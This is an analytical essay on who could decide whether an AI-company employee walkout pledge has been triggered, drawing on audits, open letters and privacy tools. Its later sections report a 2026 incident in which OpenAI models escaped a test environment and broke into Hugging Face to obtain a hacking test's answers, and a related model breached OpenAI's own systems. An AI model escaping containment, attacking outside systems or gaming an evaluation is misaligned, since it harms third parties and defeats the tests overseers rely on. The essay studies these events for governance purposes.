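The White House has also been secretive about its testing rules. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it. After a nonprofit sued for the records, the administration agreed to some kind of settlement and then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. An organizer can't sensibly tie a trigger to a test whose rules signatories can't read.

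None of this proves that a politician has changed a finding, but political direction could affect a verdict without anyone falsifying a result. An official could classify a report, or delay it with more checks until the model was already on sale, and in either case the trigger would be missed. A government that had fallen out with a company might instead welcome an early declaration that the trigger had fired. Signatories who support the government would probably suspect different verdicts from those who oppose it, which makes a split more likely even if the testers are scrupulous.

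### Why a state body might refuse

Even an institute free from political pressure would have good reason to refuse to decide whether the trigger has fired. AISI wrote in its first-year review that its tests give governments a basis "to decide if, when and how to intervene." Under a pledge, the test result would set off a work stoppage before ministers had decided anything. Elected officials could fairly object that nobody had authorized their scientists to close a company's research department.

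A stoppage would also conflict with governments' goals. According to NIST, one purpose of the American agreements is to understand the state of international competition in AI. A government that sees AI as a contest between nations will be reluctant to let its own testers make a finding that leads researchers at a leading domestic company to stop work. Civil servants would also be taking sides between an employer and its staff.

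A government that found a dangerous flaw would probably tell the company privately first. This may be best for the public, since the company can fix the flaw without publicizing it. But a company may have committed a violation in March, fixed it in April and appeared in a public report in June, so the pledge should specify whether a violation still counts after the company has fixed it.

This suggests that a government institute will rarely agree to adjudicate, though its published findings could still be useful evidence. The British institute currently looks like the better source, mainly because it is still publishing.

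### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Regulators, like employees, can also have to rely on inspectors with ties to the company they inspect. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on this problem, run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row and let the regulator strip a dishonest auditor of its certificate. Yet plants in the comparison group paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when taking the measurements properly would usually have cost more, so some auditors evidently weren't taking them.

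The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them, 233, under a new system. The other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
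- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched these checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Toward the end of the study, the researchers also sent engineers to check plants under the old system. Auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings at these plants as meeting the legal limit. For soot and other particles in the air, auditors had passed 93% of plants, but 59% of the engineers' readings were over the limit. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

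Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. The same audit firms often worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly when the plant was not their customer, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. Plants responded by cutting emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of regulatory action.

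Some false reporting continued. Every plant under the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment or the central pool achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. For example, a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings. They also found some evidence, from outside the randomized comparison, that the accuracy bonus itself helped. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

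### When the company controls the door

The lesson about money carries over fairly well to AI audits. An auditor who depends on the company for repeat business has a reason to be lenient in either field. A central pool could have paid the roughly $400,000 in computing costs for METR's analysis. Split among 200 signatories, that would be $2,000 each, which is a lot to ask of them, but a foundation could easily cover the full amount.

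METR, however, depended mainly on access, and a central pool would not have changed that. Gujarat could shut down a plant that failed to submit an audit, or cut off its water and electricity, whereas OpenAI could have turned METR away without legal penalty. If a pledge's organizer chose an evaluator at random, the company could refuse to admit them. Random assignment works only when a law or an earlier promise by the company obliges it to accept the evaluator chosen.

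There may also be too few evaluators to draw from. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms served the plants in the study. If an organizer found only three groups capable of investigating a frontier AI company, and all three hoped to be invited back by the same few AI companies, choosing among them at random would help little.

Repeat checks are more promising, though they would have to be more frequent. If each audited plant has a 20% chance of a check, an auditor who falsifies reports on ten plants has about an 89% chance that the engineers will visit at least one. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that publishes two major reports a year would have only a 36% chance of having at least one checked. Checking every report that could trigger a walkout would make more sense. A second team could reread a random sample of the transcripts, which would be especially useful when AI has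 done most of the original reading.

Paying for accuracy is harder to copy for AI evaluations. Engineers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again with the same kind of equipment and compare the numbers. A second team could also rerun a test of a model's hacking ability. But if two teams disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate, there is no measurement to establish which team was accurate and should get the bonus.

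### The audits Illinois will require

Illinois has created the kind of legal duty that METR lacked. On 6 July 2026, its governor signed a law requiring large AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the most computationally demanding models.

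These audits could suit a red-line pledge well. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The auditor must report whether they have substantially complied with the law and describe any material deviations. A pledge could be triggered when a published audit finds that the company broke its own framework in a specified way. The auditor would not need to mention the pledge. It would have a legal right to see the documents it reasonably needed, though the company could make it read them on site and restrict note-taking.

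The developer will choose the auditor and may pay it directly, but can't make the fee depend on the result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. These rules stop the crudest kind of influence, but Illinois's system is still closer to Gujarat's old one than to the experiment.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Why the company opens the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The law requires an audit |
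| Gujarat, experiment | Random draw | Central pool | The law requires an audit |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR, with free computing from OpenAI | It wants an outside investigation |
| Illinois from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The law requires an audit |

An auditor who cannot be paid by results can still hope to be rehired. Suppose a lenient auditor has a 90% chance of keeping the job each year and a strict one has a 50% chance. The lenient auditor can expect to do ten audits and the strict one only two. At $1 million an audit, leniency brings in an extra $8 million in expected fees. The Act's audit rules do not limit how many years an auditor can stay, though Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports.

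Illinois could move closer to the experiment's design without starting again. According to Levi and colleagues, a state agency can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the law. Legislators could also let the agency collect audit fees from developers and assign auditors from an approved list. Until then, signatories should treat a critical audit as strong evidence and a clean one as weaker evidence, as with METR's report.

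Delay is a bigger obstacle. The company has 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a redacted copy, so a violation in January 2028 that an auditor wrote up in December might not become public until January 2029. The company could have released several new models by then. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but exempts those reports from public records requests, so signatories might never see them.

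A company could also choose to break the law rather than publish a damaging audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered, and $3 million for each later one. Losing several hundred researchers would probably cost far more. A pledge tied to the Illinois audits should therefore set its own deadline for the report's publication and specify who decides instead if the deadline is missed.

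## The organizer as adjudicator

If an audit arrives late or a panel never rules, the organizer is the obvious person to ask, having written the pledge and holding the signatories' names. Signatories could also give the organizer the decision from the start, since one person can rule in an afternoon and can't split the vote.

An organizer who agreed to this role would have two jobs. The first is clerical work, which means checking where signatories work, counting them, and releasing their names once enough have signed. The second is judging whether an event condition has been met. The organizer can pass the judging to a panel or a vote, but somebody still has to keep the list. If the condition is a head count, whoever keeps the list effectively decides when the trigger fires.

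### One signature short at Google

The July 2026 letter Pacing the Frontier shows how much discretion a count can involve. In it, AI company staff asked the US government to help develop ways to pace AI development. Signers did not commit to any action, but the letter produced a long public list of employees at several companies, much as a pledge would once its trigger fired.

On the first day 1,134 people signed, according to akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026): 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from elsewhere. That evening Andrew Trask searched the letter's web page for company names and got 546 for Anthropic, 350 for OpenAI and 199 for Google. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, reprints his figures.

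If the letter had been a pledge that took effect once 200 people had signed at each of those three companies, it would have been nine signatures short at Google by the first count and one short by the second. Someone would have had to decide whether a security executive at Google Cloud counts as an employee of a frontier lab. The list also includes a consultant, a recruiter and several people in sales. At least three Google signers have the company's name twice in their entries, so a text search may have counted them twice.

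An organizer can influence a count this close without lying. One who wants a walkout can accept the doubtful cases and check them quickly, while a nervous one can ask for more proof or choose that week to remove people who have changed jobs.

Organizers also control how names appear. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon recalled signing the letter under a real name and the organizers deciding that the nickname was cooler. This is harmless on a letter, but an engineer scanning a pledge for colleagues she trusts might miss one listed under a nickname.

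Anyone could recount the named signers of Pacing the Frontier, but 267 people, about 24%, signed anonymously, and readers had to trust the organizers' count of them. If a pledge keeps every name secret until the trigger fires, signatories can't check any of the count themselves. The organizer could let a second person, sworn to secrecy, check a random 20 names out of 200. If 30 of the names were fake, this check would catch at least one about 97% of the time. If only five were fake, it would catch one about 41% of the time. Five fake names could decide a close count, so the second person should check every name when the count is near the threshold.

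### Who can see the names

The simplest way to protect signatories is to trust the organizers with the names. In the 2026 letter We Will Not Be Divided, employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to keep refusing Pentagon demands over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. When Engadget published *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, the letter had more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. About half of the signers kept their names private, but all were verified current employees. The organizers said they were not affiliated with any AI company, political party or advocacy group.

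The organizers worked for neither company, so neither could fire them. But an anonymous signer had to trust strangers to keep a secret that could get her fired, and readers had to trust that more than 200 unnamed people existed.

Even an honest organizer may have to give up a list of names. *Resilient Civic Participation*, by the privacy technology group Ethereum IPTF, cites the 2004 petition for a referendum on removing Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez. The petition collected 2.4 million signatures, and Luis Tascón, a member of the National Assembly, published the signers' names months before the vote. For workplace organizing lists, Ethereum IPTF expects pressure to disclose names to fall on whoever checks eligibility, which in a pledge is the organizer.

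### Spartacus.app

Spartacus.app, a website for conditional commitments, tries to reduce the danger by revealing names only when a campaign reaches its goal. The project's funding proposal on Manifund, a site that finances charitable projects, describes a hypothetical engineer called Jeremy who is worried about his AI company's next release. He starts a private campaign, his coworkers join anonymously, and the site shows how many have signed. Once enough have joined, they learn each other's names. They have promised only to join a group chat to discuss what to do next.

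Users still have to trust the site with their identities and trust that the other participants are real. Suppose a company's security team secretly starts a campaign that reveals names at 30 signatures, then adds 25 fake employees. Five real employees join, the site reveals all 30 names, and the company learns who the five are. The proposal acknowledges the risks of fake accounts and entrapment, and its defenses include identity checks and invitation codes. But stricter identity checks require giving the site more personal information, which could leak.

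The site cannot make anyone follow through, and the proposal predicts that some people will drop out. It suggests having users stake money to discourage those who aren't serious. For an employee pledge, losing a deposit would be a small penalty compared with losing a salary.

Jordan Braunstein, the founder, spent late 2024 and much of 2025 trying to start pilots with unions, political groups and nonprofits. By Braunstein's account from spring 2026, the effort stalled. Organizations were reluctant to be first, approvals took too long, and the small trials that went ahead rarely reached their thresholds or had a measurable effect. The most valuable uses often depended on a brief opportunity that outsiders couldn't predict.

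This is only weak evidence about AI employees, because most of the pilots were aimed at other people and the software had problems. Braunstein has since turned to AI safety. Nine organizations, some of them outside AI safety, signed non-binding letters of intent to try the site if it got funding. At the time, the site had enough cash for eight to ten weeks.

The project's staffing trouble may be a more useful warning. Its first engineer left in early 2025. The replacement disappeared in January 2026 without handing over the work, and a promising trial fell about three months behind. If the only person who can run a pledge's count disappears in the week it reaches the threshold, the trigger will be missed. At least one other person should be able to finish the count and release the names.

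### An escrow that nobody can open early

Psst, a nonprofit that helps whistleblowers, worked with Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab on a system that depends less on any one person's honesty. An employee submits a report, and the system checks that she works for the company. The report stays encrypted until other reports arrive about the same company and subject. A pledge could similarly keep signatures encrypted until enough people have signed.

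Checking work email addresses could expose signatories, as the author of the May 2026 proposal feared. Trapp, who wrote up the Harvard project, describes three ways to confirm where someone works without alerting the employer:

- The service can check that someone is connecting from the company's network, while disguising the connection as a visit to an ordinary website. This works poorly for small companies, and visitors may use the same network.
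- A browser extension can prove that LinkedIn or GitHub has already verified someone's work address, without revealing the full address. It also works for former employees, which is useful for whistleblowing but a flaw in a pledge, since they have no work to stop.
- The service can generate a random grocery list, which the employee sends from her work email to her personal one. The company's mail server automatically adds a digital signature, which proves that the message came from there. The random list shows that she wrote it, since otherwise she could submit any email a colleague had sent her.

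Proofs that conceal a person's identity make it harder to tell whether two proofs came from the same person, so a pledge would need some way to stop an employee with two work addresses from signing twice.

To store a report, her device encrypts it so that only the chosen recipient can read it, then splits the encrypted file into fragments held on servers run by different organizations. Suppose there are five servers and any three fragments can reassemble the file. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of breaking into each server, the chance of getting three fragments is about 0.1%, compared with 5% if one server held everything. Even then, the attacker would have only an encrypted file. The file would also survive the failure of any two servers.

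Employees would still have to trust that enough of the servers were honest and that the recipient wouldn't conspire with the server operators. In Psst's design, the recipient also chooses how many matching reports are needed before they can be opened. An organizer receiving signatures could therefore promise a threshold of 200 and set it at 20. To prevent this, the server operators would need to publish the threshold and refuse to lower it after people had begun to sign.

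Trapp describes working prototypes, but using such a system with several hundred employees who are risking their jobs would be a much harder test. The system also does not check whether a report is true, so two people who report fraud at the same company will match even if both have misread the same spreadsheet.

### When executives help with the wording

An organizer usually writes the trigger, and so influences the verdict before anyone signs. The company can therefore gain influence with little effort by helping to draft the trigger, and Pacing the Frontier shows how hard it can be to tell whether it has done so.

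Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. Its signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*. But he told reporters that OpenAI "helped participate in the language on that," according to SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*.

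A suspicious reader could see a company editing its own employees' warning. The signers asked the government to act and required nothing of their employers. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop," as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Other critics thought the big companies wanted rules that would hold back smaller competitors. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research group that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, went through the letter clause by clause and objected to cautious phrases such as "may need" and to an opening that mentioned AI's benefits before the chance that it could kill everyone.

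The organizers may simply have wanted a thousand signatures, consulted the people whose support they needed, and given up some strong language to get it. thezvi would have gone further, but considered the letter about as explicit as it could be without losing important signers. By asking for the ability to slow down later, the organizers could attract people who disagreed about whether to slow down now. Altman also told reporters openly about OpenAI's role, which makes a secret influence campaign less likely.

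Altman's remark fits either explanation, because he didn't specify which words OpenAI suggested. The ordinary explanation seems more likely for this letter, because a request for government help is stronger when the companies support it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

A pledge is different because the company's own conduct is in question. An executive could propose changing "releases a model that fails the test" to "releases a model that poses an unacceptable risk." The company could dispute the new wording indefinitely, even though it sounds tougher. An organizer who consults executives should publish the drafts and identify who asked for each change.

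The 1,324 signatures may also be a poor forecast of support for a pledge to walk out. About a quarter of the first day's signers withheld their names, compared with about half of those who signed We Will Not Be Divided. The letters differed in many ways, but one likely reason is that people feel safer signing something their boss has signed. Few bosses will sign a pledge by their employees to walk out.

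### A betting exchange that judged its own question

In 2006, TradeSports, an Irish betting exchange, had to rule on a question it had written itself about whether North Korea would successfully fire a missile that landed outside its own airspace by the end of July. North Korea tested several missiles early that month, and news reports around the world seemed to settle the question. But the exchange's rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. TradeSports decided that the department had not publicly given it, and ruled that the condition had not been met. People who had bet on a launch lost their money, and many complained that TradeSports had followed the letter of its rules and ignored their obvious purpose.

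The ruling was final, and it avoided the repeated rounds of voting that token holders later needed to settle whether a president had worn a suit. A strict reading also gives the adjudicator less room to favor one side. But a pledge organizer who read a trigger this strictly could miss a violation that everyone at the company knew about if the source named in the pledge had not reported it.

TradeSports also had two advantages that an organizer lacks. It could enforce its decision by moving money between accounts, without having to persuade the losers. And an exchange that matches bettors with each other earns its commission whichever side wins, so it has little reason to favor either side.

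### What the organizer stands to gain or lose

An organizer may have spent a year collecting signatures and may need to show donors a result. Spartacus's proposal, for example, includes finding and publishing success stories. Even an organizer who sincerely believes in the cause can be too quick to see a violation.

Signatories will allow for this. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the trigger has fired. A careful organizer would announce it 90% of the time if it had fired and 5% of the time if it hadn't, so an announcement should raise their estimate to about 95%. An eager organizer would announce it 95% of the time if it had fired and 50% of the time if it hadn't, so an announcement should raise their estimate only to about 66%, below the 80% that the colleague on a visa wants.

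But fear of retaliation discourages the organizer from declaring that the trigger has fired. An organizer who works at the company risks dismissal and is probably the first person managers will look for. The company can't fire an outsider but could sue one, perhaps for defamation or for encouraging staff to break their contracts. Spartacus's proposed annual budget set aside $3,000 for legal and accounting work, which would cover little of a legal defense against a frontier AI company. Even a weak lawsuit could help the company identify signatories if a court ordered the organizer to hand over documents that included the list.

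An organizer who also judges whether the trigger has fired may end up with both the list of names and a file of leaked evidence. Anyone who obtained both could start working out who leaked what. A panel could face a lawsuit too, but it doesn't need to hold the names.

The list gives the organizer one advantage in gathering evidence. After a rumor of a violation, the organizer can message 200 people inside the company and have answers within an hour. But many of them may be repeating the same rumor, and those with direct knowledge may breach confidentiality agreements by replying. The organizer has no right to see the underlying test report and may not have the training to understand it.

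Sometimes the company supplies the evidence. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios. The organizer of a pledge whose trigger covered such attacks could have ruled from the announcement the same day, five weeks before METR published its investigation.

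## One disputed threshold put to all four adjudicators

A trigger that covers an attack is easy to check once the company admits the attack. The Hugging Face breach also raised the harder question of whether any of OpenAI's models had reached "Critical," the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework, and people argued over it for the rest of that summer. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had set standards for suitable safeguards, so an employee pledge might use a threshold like this as its trigger.

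Nobody seems to have written such a pledge, so this section reconstructs how each adjudicator would have handled the question, using what people knew on each date and rules that a pledge could plausibly have contained.

### What "Critical" means and who decides

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model can reach the Critical cyber level in two ways. One is to find zero-days "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) The other is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets," given only a general goal. High, the level below, includes automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets," so a dispute could depend on whether a target was "hardened" or only "reasonably hardened."

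OpenAI runs tests with preset thresholds that suggest a model may have reached a level, but passing a threshold doesn't decide whether it has. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results and makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members and chair, makes the company's final decision, and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

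Employees, unlike outsiders, are entitled to ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, though OpenAI can limit what it shares when the information is highly sensitive.

### From the breach to the designation

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish. The company did not yet know whose system it was. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to a hacking test. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and mentioned a more capable, unreleased model. Three days later, OpenAI was promising a technical report but would not give a date, according to Fortune (2026).

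On 25 July, three outside experts told Fortune that OpenAI appeared to have crossed its own threshold or needed to explain why it had not (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the definition of Critical. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought it would meet the definition on a plain reading. But he noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the attack had involved flaws "of all severity levels." OpenAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether the models were Critical.

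OpenAI added on 28 July that the unreleased model was an internal prototype, which it had since deactivated. The Safety Advisory Group and the board committee would consider the case under the framework after the investigation.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a different model, the upcoming Astra, had reached the Critical level. On 18 August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra "may meet" the level. By then it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also announced that it would revise the framework.

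METR and OpenAI published their reports on the breach on 26 August. METR's terms did not allow it to rule on the threshold, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the breach a "warning shot" but did not assign the prototype a level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and was the first model designated Critical.

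The model that drove the breach is not the model that OpenAI called Critical, though the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI made the distinction slightly less clear in its technical report, where it disclosed that a relative of Astra had broken into the company's own systems on 19 July.

| Model | Part in the Hugging Face breach | Level OpenAI announced |
|---|---|---|
| Internal prototype | Drove most of it | None |
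| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 5% of the activity, by METR's estimate | High |
| Astra | None | Possibly Critical in August, Critical on 1 September |
| Internal relative of Astra | None, but broke into OpenAI's own systems | None |

### A definition about ability, and evidence about an event

The framework defines Critical by what a model can do, but until August the public had evidence only about an attack that models had carried out. A successful attack proves some ability, but it is unclear how much.

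One break-in can't show that a model could find flaws of every severity in many critical systems. It is much better evidence for the other half of the definition, which requires only a novel attack on a hardened target. Someone defending OpenAI could still have raised three objections. The definition refers to a model, but hundreds of agents had pooled their discoveries. Hugging Face might have been only "reasonably" hardened. The strategy might have been a clever mix of familiar techniques rather than a novel one.

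None of these three objections is very strong alone. But a reader who was 80% sure that each one failed, and treated them as independent, would be only about 51% sure that the prototype had reached the level. This may be why the answer seemed obvious in a newspaper interview but would have seemed much less obvious in a written ruling.

Astra presented the opposite difficulty because it reached Critical without any known attack on an outside company. An adjudicator relying on news of attacks would have had nothing to examine. The evidence came from OpenAI's internal tests, and outsiders knew of a possible problem only because OpenAI chose to announce it. In one test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and turned them into a working attack.

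### Rewriting the rule before the ruling

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It announced the revision eleven days after it first could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the framework as the company's main security document. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that in July OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the framework, which the company described as streamlining before a possible stock market listing.

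The new version could be stricter. OpenAI wrote that its new approach would extend beyond the existing framework, and it planned to involve outside organizations. But a signatory could not check this in August. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) studied twelve companies' frameworks and found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. It noted that outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable update from a retreat unless the company publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them.

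Attaching a dated copy of the framework to the pledge would have preserved the old definition of "Critical", but it could not have made OpenAI keep testing models against that definition. If the company had replaced "Critical" with new categories on 20 August, its staff might have stopped producing findings about the old category, leaving the adjudicator without new evidence. OpenAI actually judged Astra by the old wording.

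OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, offers some protection. Its top tier for hacking repeats the Critical definition almost word for word, and OpenAI commits to publishing the reasons for any material change within 30 days. A pledge could cite both documents, so that revising one would leave the definition in the other.

The company can also dispute how a rule applies without rewriting it. In February, critics accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that the framework required for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan reported OpenAI's reply that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. An adjudicator should expect the same kind of argument over "novel" or "hardened."

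### If 200 employees had signed

Suppose 200 OpenAI employees had promised in June to stop work if any of the company's models reached the Critical cyber level, and had attached the 2025 framework to the pledge. By OpenAI's account, the trigger had fired by 1 September at the latest. It had probably fired by early August, when tests first suggested that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's announcements contain no such finding about the prototype, so a verdict reached in July could not be checked against an agreed answer.

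#### The signatories

With a petition of 20 people and a four-day ballot, the signatories could have voted by the end of July, but on 25 July most of them would have known little more than newspaper readers did. Only a few OpenAI staff had used the prototype. In May, one internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders handling a related security problem in early July had not understood what this meant. Signatories could have asked for the Safety Advisory Group's view, but it was not due to consider the case until the investigation ended. "Not yet" would probably have won if it had been on the ballot.

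By 18 August, the signatories would have had better access to evidence than outsiders. Many would have seen training stop, and they could have requested a summary of Astra's test results. They would probably have disagreed over whether "may meet" was enough, and might also have disagreed over whether there was any point in leaving a company that had already paused some of the work they feared. Managers could have quoted Altman, who said it was "a good time to slow down." Anyone holding shares would also have been thinking about the possible listing.

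The reports of 26 August gave a lot of information about the breach but did not establish Astra's level, so a second vote that week would probably have split much the same way.

#### The panel

On 25 July, an outside panel would have had the framework, the two companies' announcements and a list of questions OpenAI was not answering. If the panel had seven days to rule and could extend that once by another seven, a complaint made on 21 July would have required a verdict by 4 August at the latest. OpenAI first mentioned Astra's level three days later, so the panel would have ruled on the prototype alone.

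The panel's votes on the individual objections could easily have conflicted with its members' views on the final question. Suppose two of the five panelists reject all three objections to calling the prototype Critical, while the other three each accept a single, different objection. Every objection then fails by four votes to one, which suggests that the trigger has fired. Yet three panelists think it has not, because each accepts an objection that is enough to clear the company. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. A pledge can avoid a dispute over it by specifying in advance whether the panel votes on each point or only on the final question.

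A new complaint about Astra on 7 August would have required an answer by 21 August. By then OpenAI had twice acknowledged that the model might be Critical, but its phrase "cannot rule out" could mean a 10% or a 90% chance. If the panel had demanded proof that Critical was more likely than not, it might have cleared the company, and OpenAI's announcement on 1 September would have contradicted that decision.

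The panel could instead have taken the same precaution as OpenAI, which sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule this out. That would have allowed a verdict on 7 August. But the precaution is less disruptive for OpenAI, which adds safeguards, than for 200 people who would have to stop work.

The reports of 26 August would have given the panel evidence on both sides of the prototype question. OpenAI's technical report concluded that agents could successfully attack "hardened production environments," which weakens one objection. But its summary stated that sharing discoveries had taken the agents "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone," which supports another.

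OpenAI could have pressured the panel by offering access to the test results on restrictive terms. Panelists' ties to rival companies would also have been a problem, particularly since Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached real systems during testing.

#### The evaluators and institutes

On 25 July, METR had not yet agreed terms with OpenAI. By 18 August its investigators had been inside the company, but their terms did not cover the threshold, so their report on 26 August could not have given signatories a verdict on it. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, so signatories would also have received two long, unreconciled accounts on the same day.

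Britain's institute had tested GPT-5.6 Sol by 21 July, when OpenAI cited the results as a sign of how long models could now sustain an attack. But Sol had played the smaller part in the breach. On 7 August, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" on Astra. An institute with early access might have had an answer by late August, but it would have needed permission to publish anything confidential. The British institute published findings on Astra's conduct in September.

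Two evaluators might have appeared to disagree only because they were studying different models. One could have correctly found that the prototype fell short of the threshold, while the other correctly found that Astra met it. OpenAI could have pressured the evaluators by controlling their access. A government could have pressured its own institute to say nothing until officials had decided what to do.

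#### The organizer

The organizer could have ruled first, on the day of OpenAI's announcement, and by 25 July could have quoted three experts in support. Some organizers might well have been ready to do so. Encode AI, whose general counsel was one of those three experts, had backed Pacing the Frontier.

If the verdict on 25 July had been yes, 200 people would have walked out over the prototype. OpenAI disclosed a month later that it had stopped all training and use of that model the same day. The company could have announced this on Monday morning and asked the signatories what more they wanted, and some would probably have gone back.

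A more patient organizer might have waited for Astra and ruled on 7 or 18 August if "may" was enough, or on 1 September if it was not. The 26 August reports would have added little that an organizer without technical staff could use.

A single organizer can't issue a split ruling, but other people can still reject the ruling in public. Signatories who had noticed Johnson's doubt about severity levels would have wondered whether the organizer had considered it. Campaigners and donors who wanted a walkout could have pressed the organizer to rule early that the threshold had been met, and OpenAI's lawyers could have pressed for delay.

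An organizer who ruled in July might have felt vindicated by the September designation, but it was for a different model, which the organizer had not considered in July. Signatories deciding whether to trust that organizer next time should give little credit for the designation.

### What the pledge itself would have changed

OpenAI voluntarily supplied nearly all the useful evidence about Astra. If the pledge had existed, OpenAI's leaders would have known that they could lose 200 researchers by using the word "Critical". They might have published less, chosen vaguer language or finished revising the framework first. All four adjudicators might then have known less than they do in this reconstruction.

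A trigger based on how OpenAI responds to a result would give it less reason to hide the result. Signatories could promise to stop work only if OpenAI kept developing a Critical model without adequate safeguards. But they would then have had to decide whether OpenAI had halted development, because it paused some training for two weeks while continuing smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, four days before it designated Astra as Critical. When it announced that designation, it also declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI therefore claimed to have the danger under control from the moment it publicly acknowledged having a Critical model.

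The ratings below apply to an event condition like this one if the organizer has settled the voting rules and named any panel in advance.

| Test | Signatories, by vote | Named panel | External evaluators and institutes | Organizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Medium risk. Hundreds of voters are hard to bribe, but shares and managers push most of them the same way. | Lower risk if signatories approve the members and pay is fixed. One hidden tie could still discredit a verdict. | High risk. Private groups need the company's invitation, and institutes answer to governments. | High risk. One person faces both supporters who want a walkout and a company that can sue. |
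| Speed | About a week, including the petition. | One to two weeks from a complaint. | Weeks or months, and perhaps no verdict at all. | The same day, if the facts are public. |
| Competence | Uneven. A few voters may know the model well, while most rely on colleagues or the news. | Good on wording, but weak on facts that the company withholds. | Best on technical evidence, though often only for questions the company has agreed to. | Weak, unless the company admits the facts and the wording is plain. |
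| Confidentiality | Poor for evidence, which hundreds must see. A secret ballot protects individual votes. | Good. Five people can guard a file and need not know who signed. | Good for company secrets, and no need for names. The company may control what signatories can read. | Risky. One person may hold both the names and leaked evidence. |
| Split verdict | High risk on a close question, because the count reveals the doubters. A wide margin reassures everyone. | Medium risk. Members may agree on the facts and divide over the wording. | Medium risk. One evaluator gives one answer, but two may test different models or use different methods. | Low risk of a formal split, but high risk that experts or signatories reject the ruling. |

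## Combining adjudicators and settling disagreement

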